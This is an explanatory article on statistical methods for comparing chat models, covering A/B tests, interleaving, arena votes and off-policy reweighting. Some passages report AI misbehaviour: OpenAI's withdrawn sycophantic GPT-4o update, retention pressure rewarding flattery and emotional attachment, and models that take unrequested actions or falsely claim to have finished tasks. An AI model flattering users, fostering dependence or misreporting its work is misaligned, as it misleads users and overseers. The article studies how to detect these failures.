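Randomization makes the two groups of users alike at the start. But once people see how their model responds, they begin to write differently, and the contexts in the two groups diverge.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of OpenAI's DALL-E, without telling them which, and asked each person to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people with DALL-E 2, and their pictures scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084, which was about half of the total gain, and the rest came from the change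 in the prompts.

That even split depends on which users' prompts are held fixed. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written by DALL-E 3 users did only 0.0020 better than those written by DALL-E 2 users, a difference that could be due to chance. With the DALL-E 3 users' prompts held fixed, switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 therefore improved results by 0.0164 − 0.0020 = 0.0144, or 88% of the total. The experiment used images and independent prompts, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect in chat, where each reply also becomes part of the next context.

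In the flattery example, suppose that B's warmth encourages people to confide in it, so that personal chats rise to 60% of its traffic while A's stay at 50%. B's arm now flatters in 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% = 8.4% of chats, against 6% for A. The gap of 2.4 points is B's total effect, and a forecast of what a launch would do should include all of it, because B causes the extra personal chats. But on equal contexts the gap is still 1.5 points, and the other 0.9 comes from the change in traffic. The 2.4-point gap is therefore the wrong answer for an analyst who wants to know how the models reply to the same person in the same situation, even though the experiment is valid.

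A partial remedy is to compare only the first reply to each user after assignment. At that point nobody has reacted to the new model, so the contexts still match on average. This discards most of the data and misses any behavior that develops over a long conversation.

The same divergence can distort ratings. In the OpenHands test of GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4, rated sessions with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages. Chen and colleagues took this to mean that people gave up earlier, but users could also have sent fewer messages because the model needed less guidance. Across their data, users who left ratings had sent more messages than those who didn't. If a model changes how long people stay, it may also change who leaves a rating, and random assignment doesn't prevent that.

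### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed an A/B test. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and report that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

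The company's offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, also generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did notice that HH was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

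Neither account suggests that the random assignment failed. The test estimated HH's effect on ratings and usage, and flattery can raise both. The ratings were an especially poor check because the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by what it had trained the model to obtain.

By contrast, Meta's live test of a model called V12 exposed a problem because it measured something different enough from the training reward. A reward model trained on user traffic had preferred V12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%, but Nie and colleagues found that engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test.

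An A/B test also measures a difference between two versions, so it can't show whether the baseline is acceptable. OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, included among the updates that were too sycophantic. A sycophancy grader applied to both arms could have shown that HH was worse than the March version, but OpenAI would have needed an absolute standard to reject both.

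Sample size was probably not the obstacle, since a few thousand graded replies are enough to detect a difference of one or two percentage points in a common behavior. Rare harms require much larger samples. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test would need about 112,000 users per arm to detect a 50% increase in that share.

### Whether A/B tests select for retention

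Some critics see the GPT-4o case as part of a general tendency. A company tests each update and keeps those that raise retention, the rate at which users come back. Over many updates this works like natural selection, whatever the engineers intend. An update can raise retention by making the model more helpful, but also by making it flatter users, ask unnecessary follow-up questions, avoid admitting ignorance or encourage emotional attachment, and these changes may be easier to achieve.

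There is some evidence for each step. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important yardstick at OpenAI by April 2025, and that an internal memo that October set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may both write such messages and stay longer.

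*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments, including a live study of 800 people. It varied the instructions of a single model, GPT-4o, so differences between models could not explain the results. But the non-sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study therefore compared approval with condemnation, and a neutral model might have done as well as the flattering one.

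The strongest objection is that A/B tests apply only weak selection pressure. A decision to launch or not conveys at most one bit of information, and picking the best of five candidates conveys a little over two. Training applies far more pressure. But companies can also select before the live test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts how a change to an assistant will affect engagement. It relies mainly on a classifier that estimates whether a user will return within six hours. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the system never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction. Meta has used it to choose among training checkpoints and tune system prompts, so it can select candidates for predicted engagement before any user sees them.

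Another reply is that the metric is at fault. Random assignment works with any outcome measure, and a company can count flattery in each arm as easily as return visits. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it played down time spent and clicks but kept daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness. Shifting the emphasis to return visits would not by itself have stopped HH, which did well on daily returns.

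A better answer is to use guardrail metrics, which are outcomes that a company isn't trying to improve but won't allow to get worse. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, and recommends running language-model judges on data from the A/B test. Distinguishing flattery rates of 6% and 7.5% this way would require grading about 8,600 replies per arm, given the design effect of 1.95.

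The metric is therefore at fault, but the critics are right that retention is easier to measure. A product logs it automatically for every user, whereas someone has to think of a behavior and build a grader before a test can count it. Meta's two papers describe recent live tests of chat models in detail, and the main outcome in both is engagement. OpenAI's stated policy went further after the GPT-4o episode. The company added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems even when A/B results look good.

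## Comparing two models within the same user: interleaving and its substitutes in chat

Much of the noise in an A/B test comes from differences between people. Some users give a thumbs-up to nearly everything and others never rate at all, so both test groups have to be large before these differences average out. A within-user comparison reduces this noise because each person serves as their own control.

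Suppose an outcome has variance σ² across users under each system, and a user's outcomes under the two systems have correlation ρ. An A/B test that splits N users evenly estimates the difference with variance 4σ²/N. A test that measures all N users under both systems has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, which is smaller by a factor of 2/(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the within-user test needs a quarter as many users for the same precision.

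### Interleaving in search

Interleaving merges two rankings into one list and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015) describes the most widely used version, team-draft interleaving, in which the two rankers take turns adding results to the list, as two captains take turns picking players.

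Suppose ranker 1 returns the results P, Q, R, S and ranker 2 returns Q, T, P, U. Ranker 1 wins a coin toss and adds its top result, P, to the list. Ranker 2 then adds its highest result that isn't on the list yet, Q. Ranker 2 wins the toss for the next round and adds T, and ranker 1 adds R because Q is already taken. The user sees P, Q, T, R. If they click Q and T, ranker 2 wins this search by two clicks to none. When both rankings start with the same results, those results go at the top and count for neither ranker. A user who clicked at random would favor neither ranker on average.

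*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) compares this with two alternatives. Balanced interleaving takes top results from each ranking in numbers that differ by at most one, and can credit a click to both rankers. It can give biased results when the two lists are nearly identical. Probabilistic interleaving draws results at random, favoring those a ranker placed high, and averages the credit over all the ways the merged list could have arisen. Its lists can look quite different from either ranker's own.

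### How much faster it is, and how often it agrees with an A/B test

Airbnb's users travel about twice a year and may search for days before they book, so its A/B tests take weeks. Airbnb's version of team-draft interleaving tosses the coin once per search and compares the two rankers' picks in pairs. When a user books a listing, each search that showed it counts as a win for the ranker that supplied it in that search. Zhang and colleagues found that this method needed about one fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test needed for similar statistical power. In one trial, they put a random listing at the top of the results. Interleaving detected the harm to bookings with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

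The paper also reports a gain in sensitivity of up to 100 times from a different method, which Airbnb calls counterfactual evaluation. Each user sees one ranker's complete list while the system computes the other's in the background. If the user books a listing, the analyst checks how much higher or lower the other ranker would have placed it. One metric built this way was about 100 times as sensitive as an A/B test, but the main metric was only about 15 times as sensitive.

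Airbnb had 29 cases in which an interleaving test and a later A/B test compared nearly the same pair of rankers. The two agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Some of the disagreements will also come from errors in the A/B tests, which are noisy too.

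Agreement depends heavily on what the A/B test measures. Schuth and colleagues studied 38 such pairs from a commercial web search engine, with over 3 billion clicks. Team-draft interleaving agreed with eight different A/B metrics between 42% and 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was lowest for metrics of how long users took to click. When the researchers credited only clicks that a classifier labeled as satisfying, agreement with the A/B count of searches with satisfying clicks rose from 71% to 87%.

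Pairing alone is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gain, which by the formula above would need a correlation of 0.96. Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, identify another source of the gain. If people leave the page once they find what they want, a good result from one ranker takes clicks away from the other, which widens the gap in clicks between them. In their model, interleaving has no advantage over A/B testing if people keep looking whatever they have found. The model treats every search as independent, so it leaves out the benefit of pairing. But it suggests that part of the gain depends on results competing on the same page, and answers from two chat models don't compete this way if they are given on different days.

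Interleaving can also mislead because it makes the two rankers' results compete. Airbnb tested a ranker that moved some listings up to serve a secondary goal without reducing bookings. The A/B test, in which each user saw only one ranking, found no change in bookings. Interleaving found a significant drop, because the old ranker's picks looked better beside the new ones in the merged list.

### When team-draft interleaving picks the wrong ranker

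Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) prove with a small example in *Taking the Counterfactual Online* that interleaving can favor the ranker that gets fewer clicks. Ranker 1 orders three documents X, Y, Z, and ranker 2 orders them Y, Z, X. Users look at the first position every time, the second 90% of the time and the third 80%. When they look at a document, they click X 10% of the time, Y never and Z always.

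On its own, ranker 1 gets 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90 clicks per search. Ranker 2 gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98, so it is better. Team-draft interleaving can merge the lists in four equally likely ways.

| Merged list | Ranker that added each document | Ranker 1 wins | Ranker 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1, 2, 1 | 82.0% | 0% |
| X, Y, Z | 1, 2, 2 | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| Y, X, Z | 2, 1, 1 | 81.8% | 0% |
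| Y, X, Z | 2, 1, 2 | 1.8% | 72.8% |
| Average | | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Ranker 1 wins more searches, and more data would only make this wrong answer look more certain. Ranker 2 places Z higher, but this advantage doesn't affect the result, because Z comes last in all four merged lists and each ranker gets the credit for it half the time. Ranker 1 always gets the credit for X. Oosterhuis and de Rijke construct similar examples for probabilistic interleaving and for a third method, optimized interleaving.

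They also simulated 1,000 comparisons between rankers. Every interleaving method picked the wrong ranker in at least 2.2% of comparisons, even after 3 million searches, mostly where the rankers' click rates differed by less than 1%. Their alternative weights each click by one divided by the probability that the user looked at that document, and it chooses which lists to show to make the estimate as precise as possible. It is unbiased if the analyst knows how often users look at each position. It needed half as much data as A/B testing in one of two simulated datasets, but its advantage was less clear in the other. The simulated users kept looking regardless of what they had already found. Iizuka and colleagues expect no gain from interleaving in that case, so the simulation provides little evidence about speed with real users.

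*Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* (2022) keeps the simple balanced merge and reweights the clicks to give an unbiased estimate. It reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over ten live experiments, so the bias can be removed without losing much speed.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the bias hardly matters in practice, because moving a listing by one place makes little difference to users. Their evidence is that one of their counterfactual metrics matched A/B results slightly better when it ignored shifts of up to two places than when it ignored only one-place shifts (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.64). With 30 experiments, that difference is too small to settle the matter. Even so, a 2.2% error rate is small compared with Airbnb's 18% rate of disagreement with A/B tests, so the bias matters most to a company choosing between two very similar rankers.

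### Why a preference is not an effect size

Even when interleaving picks the better ranker, it doesn't measure how much better that ranker is. It records what users do when they see results from both rankers, but after a launch they see results from only one. A ranker that is slightly better on every search could win nearly all the comparisons yet increase purchases by only a fraction of a percent.

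Amazon uses past experiments to predict A/B results from interleaving results. In *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2023) fitted a straight line through the origin to 75 pairs of interleaving and A/B results. For one new ranker, the line predicted a change of −0.32% in a user metric, and the A/B test found −0.15%, with a confidence interval from −0.42% to +0.12%. The interleaving test used about 1% as many samples as the A/B test. For a second metric, the prediction was −0.07% and the A/B result was +0.15%, though neither was distinguishable from zero. A chat company would need dozens of its own paired experiments to fit such a line.

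### Switching models between turns

A page of search results is still usable when its items come from two rankers, but a chat reply usually isn't a list of separate items. If model A writes the first paragraph and model B the second, the user reads a reply that neither would have written, and a thumbs-up can't be divided between the models. No published study appears to have interleaved two chat models by merging their output into one reply and attributing the user's reactions to each model's part. Interleaving might work when the reply is a list, such as five restaurant suggestions that the user can click.

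The nearest substitute is to choose a model at random for each turn. This estimates the effect of having A rather than B write the next reply, averaged over conversations that both have helped to write. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024) tested this method on Chai, an entertainment chat app, in a 30-day A/B test that picked one of three small models at random for each reply. Users of the mixture were more engaged than users of any of the three models alone or of the much larger GPT-3.5. Averaging the three models' engagement results would therefore have underestimated the mixture's.

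Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much one model's turns affect the next model's reply. They had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, and a second model write the last one. They compared the resulting score with the score when the second model wrote the whole conversation. They tested nine models on following instructions that accumulate over three turns. The effect of switching on success rates ranged from a loss of nearly 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score partly depends on how well the first model handled the early instructions, so not all of the change reflects a difference in the second model's behavior.

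Most of the variation fitted a simple sum. The effect of model A's turns on model B's score is roughly

average effect + (influence of A) + (susceptibility of B).

When two models continue the same history, the average effect and A's influence apply to both and cancel out, but the difference in susceptibility remains. On the instruction test, GPT-5-nano's susceptibility was +7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was −4.2, so comparing them on histories that other models wrote would shrink Sonnet's lead by about 12 points. Randomizing the turns would not remove this bias. Its size depends on the task. On a test with questions about a passage, switching moved scores by at most about 4 points.

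Imitation of style is a likely cause. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of recorded dialogues and had them write the sixth. The models adapted their language to the earlier turns, and adapted differently to the speaker whose role they were taking over. In a chat where models alternate, B may pick up A's length, formatting or warmth, so grading B's reply for flattery would partly measure A. Always letting A start would make this worse, because B would always have A's style to copy and A often wouldn't have B's.

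### Switching models between conversations

If the model switches only when the user starts a new conversation, each conversation's history comes from a single model. The estimand is the difference between the models for people who use both. If the product has no memory, only the user's habits and expectations carry over, though these may still be considerable. A user who has had a week of long, warm replies may find the next model curt, even if its name is hidden.

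The usual safeguard is to give half the users A and then B, and the other half B and then A. Let d be the true difference between B and A, t a change over time that affects everyone, and c_A and c_B the effects that a period with A or B has on the period after it. The change from the first period to the second is d + t + c_A in the first group and −d + t + c_B in the second. Half the difference between the groups is

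d + (c_A − c_B)/2.

Balancing the order removes t, but it removes the carryover only if the carryover is the same for both models. In the flattery example, B's rate on an even mix of topics is 1.5 points higher than A's. Suppose people who use B for a week learn to ask for validation, which raises flattery by 1 point the following week, and a week with A has no such effect. The estimated gap will then be 1.5 + (0 − 1)/2 = 1.0 point. Using only the first period would remove the bias, but that is an A/B test, with no gain from pairing.

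Saved memory can also cause carryover between models, without going through the user. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents between three models along with their stored state, and measured how often they still complied after pressure. Agents that moved to Gemma behaved more like the model they had come from, while agents that moved to GLM behaved more like GLM on its own. The differences were small, at most 3.3 points, but balancing the order of the models can't remove carryover that depends on the receiving model.

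### Blind side-by-side votes

Public arenas avoid mixed histories by showing two complete replies at once. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes the best-known one. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. They vote for one, declare a tie or reject both, and see the models' names only afterwards. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

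The basic estimand is a win rate, the probability that a visitor prefers A's reply to B's when they see both. To rank many models at once, the arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score s such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

A lead of 0.4 corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. Like interleaving, the win rate measures which model people prefer, not how much better it is. If A is marginally better on 60% of prompts and dangerously wrong on the rest, it can still win 60% of the votes. The result also applies only to the people who visit an arena and the prompts they try there.

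Carryover is small because the conversations are short, with 1.3 turns on average. A visitor who continues has read both replies, so A's second context includes a reaction to something B wrote. Contrast is the more serious problem, as in Airbnb's test of the ranker with a secondary goal. A plain answer may satisfy someone who sees it alone but lose to a more elaborate one beside it. The bias could also work against flattery, if a frank reply makes the flattering one look insincere.

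Some voters may favor whichever reply is on the left. Randomly assigning the models to sides keeps this bias from helping either model, but the bias still pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a fifth of voters always choose the left and the others prefer A 60% of the time, A's measured win rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60% = 58%.

Randomization can't correct for length and style, because they are part of the replies. Similarly, Schuth and colleagues note that highlighted titles and the length of the text preview affect clicks in search. In 2024 the arena's operators introduced "style control", which adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms. The adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting. But a longer reply sometimes wins because the extra detail is useful, and the adjustment then removes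 some of the real difference in quality along with the bias.

For an analyst studying model behavior, the replies may be more useful than the votes. Both models answered the same first message, so a grader can count flattery in each model's replies without using the votes.

### Unequal sampling and the arena today

The arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on closely matched models, where the ranking was least certain. In the data they published, GPT-4 Turbo had met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and Llama 2 7B in only 106. The margin of error on its win rate was therefore about 1.5 points against Claude 2.1 and 6.6 against Llama 2 7B. Unequal sampling leaves both win rates unbiased but can affect the overall scores, because a model's score depends somewhat on which opponents it has faced. The operators correct for this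 by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that weighting could not repair all of the arena's unfairness. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A company with more of the data can train its models to suit the arena's voters. Some companies could also test several versions privately and release only the best, and Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would exceed their true score by about two standard errors on average.

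The operators disputed some of the figures. They replied that any developer could submit models, that it wasn't unfair if one chose to submit more than another, and that they published scores only for public models. This last policy resolves the statistical objection if the published score uses only votes cast after the developer chose which version to release, since the luck that helped a version get chosen doesn't carry over to new votes. It doesn't resolve the objection about training, and a company with 27 attempts can still pick the version whose style voters like best.

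The arena, now called Arena, still offers blind battles and a public leaderboard, but it also sells detailed evaluations to AI developers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which makes its rules on sampling and private testing more important. A competitor, Yupp, announced its closure in March 2026 after attracting 1.3 million users, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

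In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. IT之家's report on the deal, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), describes a new alignment ranking that covers whether models take unrequested actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Preference votes alone would be a poor measure of false completion claims, because a user who believes the claim may well vote for the model that made it.

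## Reweighting logged replies to estimate how another model would have done

Importance weighting estimates how users would rate a new model's replies by reusing the ratings they have already given to another model's replies. It weights each rating by how likely the new model is to write that reply, relative to the model that wrote it. Unlike A/B tests and blind votes, it doesn't require showing the new model's replies to live users.

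### The inverse-propensity estimator

Let x be a context, a a reply and r the user's rating of it. Each logged reply gets the weight

w = target(a | x) / logging(a | x),

where target(a | x) and logging(a | x) are the probabilities that the target policy and the logging policy write reply a in context x. The inverse-propensity estimate of the target's average rating is the mean of w × r over the n logged replies:

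(1/n) × Σ w × r.

To see why this is unbiased, take one context and average over everything the logging policy might have written there. Each reply occurs with probability logging(a | x), so the expected value of w × r is

Σ logging(a | x) × [target(a | x) / logging(a | x)] × r̄(x, a) = Σ target(a | x) × r̄(x, a),

where r̄(x, a) is the average rating that the reply would get in that context. The logging probability cancels and leaves the average rating of the target policy.

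Reweighting requires overlap, meaning the logging policy must have some chance of writing every reply the target might write. The probabilities used in the weights must also be correct. But the analyst doesn't need to know anything about the users, because once the context is fixed, their tastes can't affect which reply they get.

Suppose that a model answers either directly or warmly, and that users give a thumbs-up (1) or a thumbs-down (0).

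| Reply | Logging policy | Target policy | Weight | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.7 |

A log of 1,000 replies would contain about 800 direct ones with 400 thumbs-up and 200 warm ones with 140. The estimate is

(400 × 0.5 + 140 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.62,

compared with 0.54 for the logging policy. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500. Half of the log's information is gone, because 200 warm replies have to stand in for 600.

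### Self-normalized, clipped and doubly robust estimates

The plain estimate is sensitive to how many warm replies the log happens to contain. If chance produces 220 instead of 200, with the same mean ratings, the estimate rises from 0.62 to 0.657. The self-normalized estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of replies:

Σ w × r / Σ w.

The total weight in that log is 1,050, so the estimate is 657 / 1,050 = 0.626. Unlike the plain estimate, it can't fall outside the range of the ratings, but it has a small bias in small samples. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as giving up exact unbiasedness for typically lower variance.

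Clipping puts a ceiling c on the weights:

(1/n) × Σ min(w, c) × r.

Clipping the weights prevents a few replies from dominating the estimate, but it introduces a bias that doesn't shrink as the log grows. With a ceiling of 2, the estimate in the example is 0.48, which is below the mean rating of either kind of reply. Dividing by the total of the clipped weights brings the estimate back to 0.60.

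The doubly robust estimator, which appeared earlier as a way to correct for the choice of model, also works for replies. It needs a prediction q(x, a) of the rating each reply would get:

(1/n) × Σ [Σ_b target(b | x) × q(x, b) + w × (r − q(x, a))].

The inner sum, over every reply b that the target might write, is the target's predicted rating. As before, the second term corrects it with the weighted prediction errors. If q is 0.6 for every reply, the predicted part is 0.6 and the correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = +0.02, which gives the correct value of 0.62. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimator keeps its double protection when applied to logged feedback on replies. The estimator requires an extra model, whose errors are still multiplied by the importance weights.

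| Method, with 1,000 ratings | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.62 | 0.031 |
| Self-normalized | 0.62 | 0.021 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.48 | 0.021 |
| Doubly robust, perfect predictions | 0.62 | 0.021 |
| Deploying the target policy | 0.62 | 0.015 |

Here, self-normalizing improves precision almost as much as a perfect prediction model would, and it takes no extra work. Its estimate is about as precise as one from 500 live-test ratings, which matches the effective sample size. Plain weighting is noisier, and its estimate is only as precise as one from about 240 live-test ratings.

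### What happens with whole replies

A chat model has far more than two possible replies. It writes one token at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore a product too:

w = ratio for token 1 × ratio for token 2 × … × ratio for the last token,

where each ratio is the target's probability for that token, given everything before it, divided by the logging policy's.

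The average ratio is 1 at every position, but the average squared ratio is higher, and it determines the effective sample size of the log. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the ratios are independent, the mean squared weight of a reply is the product of the mean squared ratios of its tokens. A mean squared ratio of 1.02 per token, for example, corresponds to a target probability that is typically about 14% above or below the logging model's.

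| Reply length | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 20,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.5 | 13,500 |
| 100 tokens | 7.2 | 2,800 |
| 200 tokens | 52 | 380 |
| 500 tokens | 20,000 | 1 |

At 500 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, 20,000 rated replies are worth about one.

Real tokens aren't independent, but there is evidence that the weights grow in roughly this way. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) measured the logarithm of the weight during training and found that its spread grew roughly as the square root of the reply's length, as it would for independent tokens. The paper also proves that the logarithm is approximately normal for long replies. If it is normal in the 500-token case, the median weight is about 0.007, and about 16 of the 20,000 replies carry half of the expected total. Most logs will then give a plain estimate that is too low, and a few will give one that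 is much too high. The effective sample size calculated from the log will also tend to be too high, because the largest weights are too rare to appear in it.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the doubly robust estimator's correction term nearly vanishes and the prediction model's bias remains.

Some methods for training language models replace the same product of ratios with the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the typical ratio per token. This keeps training stable, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that it introduces a bias that depends on length. It would be useless for evaluation because a weight of 0.007 over 500 tokens has a geometric mean of 0.99, so nearly every reply would count equally and the estimate for the target would be close to the logging model's own average.

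Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the token in question, which is exact for training and has lower variance than multiplying them all. An evaluator could do the same for an outcome that depends only on the start of a reply, such as whether the user stops reading after the first sentence, but would have to multiply the ratios for every token to estimate a rating of the whole reply.

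### Hidden probabilities, truncated sampling and many turns

Computing the weights requires the probability of every logged token under both models, which many companies don't release. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest fine-tuning a model to imitate the logged replies and using its probabilities instead. Small errors multiply here too, so a model that overstates each token's probability by 1% overstates the probability of a 500-token reply by a factor of about 145.

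A company that owns the model should record the probabilities when the model writes the reply. Recomputing them later can give different numbers, because training software and serving software don't calculate in exactly the same way. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the two sets of probabilities agreed closely early in training but diverged as the model became more confident.

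Sampling settings can eliminate the overlap. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of p, and gives every other token a probability of zero. If 1% of the target's tokens would fall outside the tokens the logging model keeps, only 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of the target's 500-token replies could appear in the log. If the logging model always picks the most likely token, there is no overlap unless the target would write the same text.

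*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two fixes used in training. The first applies the logging model's list of permitted tokens to the target as well. In evaluation, the analyst then estimates how this restricted version of the target would do, rather than the target itself. The second turns truncation off while collecting the data, but users then occasionally see strange words that truncation normally prevents.

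The weight for a whole conversation is the product of the weights for each reply, so its mean square grows with the number of turns. Five replies of 500 tokens each would have a mean squared weight of about 3 × 10²¹. The user's messages don't add to this, because their probability, given the conversation so far, is the same under both models and cancels from the ratio.

In other fields, analysts avoid the long product by weighting situations instead of histories. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) compares how often the two policies reach each state at each step. This works when many paths lead to the same state, as in a board game. A conversation's state is its entire text, which almost never recurs, so the analyst has to replace it with a summary, such as "a coding chat with a frustrated user", and assume that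 the summary captures everything that affects what follows. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the logged interactions instead of weighting them, then runs the target policy in it. The estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts responses to behavior that may not be in the log.

### Weighting the choice of model

Token probabilities and the product of their ratios are unnecessary if the choice of model was randomized. Suppose a company assigns each conversation to model A or B with equal probability, and is considering a router that would send personal chats to A and coding chats to B. Each conversation whose assignment matches the router's choice gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the others get 0. About half of the log remains, however long the conversations are.

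*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a version for single replies. Each model writes an answer, the system shows one at random, and the user rates it without having to compare two long texts.

Reweighting requires that the target policy choose only among models already in the log. An analyst can use a log of replies from models A and B to evaluate any router between them, but not a new model C. The company also has to know the probability that each request was assigned to each model. If users picked the model themselves, the analyst must estimate these probabilities, and hidden confounders can bias the result.

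### Coarse actions

The direct-or-warm example treats all warm replies as one action. Its weights are 0.5 and 3 whether the replies contain 20 tokens or 2,000. Xie and colleagues calculate what such grouping gains. If the outcome depends only on the group, replacing each reply's weight with its group's weight leaves the estimate unbiased and removes a variance of

average of [(group's outcome)² × variance of the weights within the group].

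With whole replies, nearly all the variance is within groups.

This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the target's warm replies would please users as much as the logging model's did. Suppose the target is worse at writing warm replies, and they would get 0.6 instead of 0.7. Its true average is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, but the estimate from the log will still be 0.62, however large the log becomes. Coarse weights are therefore best suited to evaluating changes in when a model does something, with the same model still writing the text.

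*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) reweights logged replies from a health coach built on a Qwen3 model that could read users' wearable data. Seven students used the coach and gave star ratings to 280 of its 350 replies. The paper reduces each reply to two choices: which tool it used (web search, code, email or none) and whether its style was concise or detailed. It then compares four policies, including always using a tool and never using one. It evaluates each turn separately and makes no claim about the value of a whole conversation. Ozolcer and Bae used self-normalized weights for an objective score, based mainly on whether tools worked, and a doubly robust estimate for satisfaction that also corrected for who left ratings. They clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

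Always using a tool got the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one got 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the researchers combined the components. They gave tool success more weight for students with high health literacy and satisfaction more weight for the rest. On the unweighted objective score, always using a tool came last of the four policies (0.229) and never using one came first (0.328). Always using a tool also did slightly worse on satisfaction.

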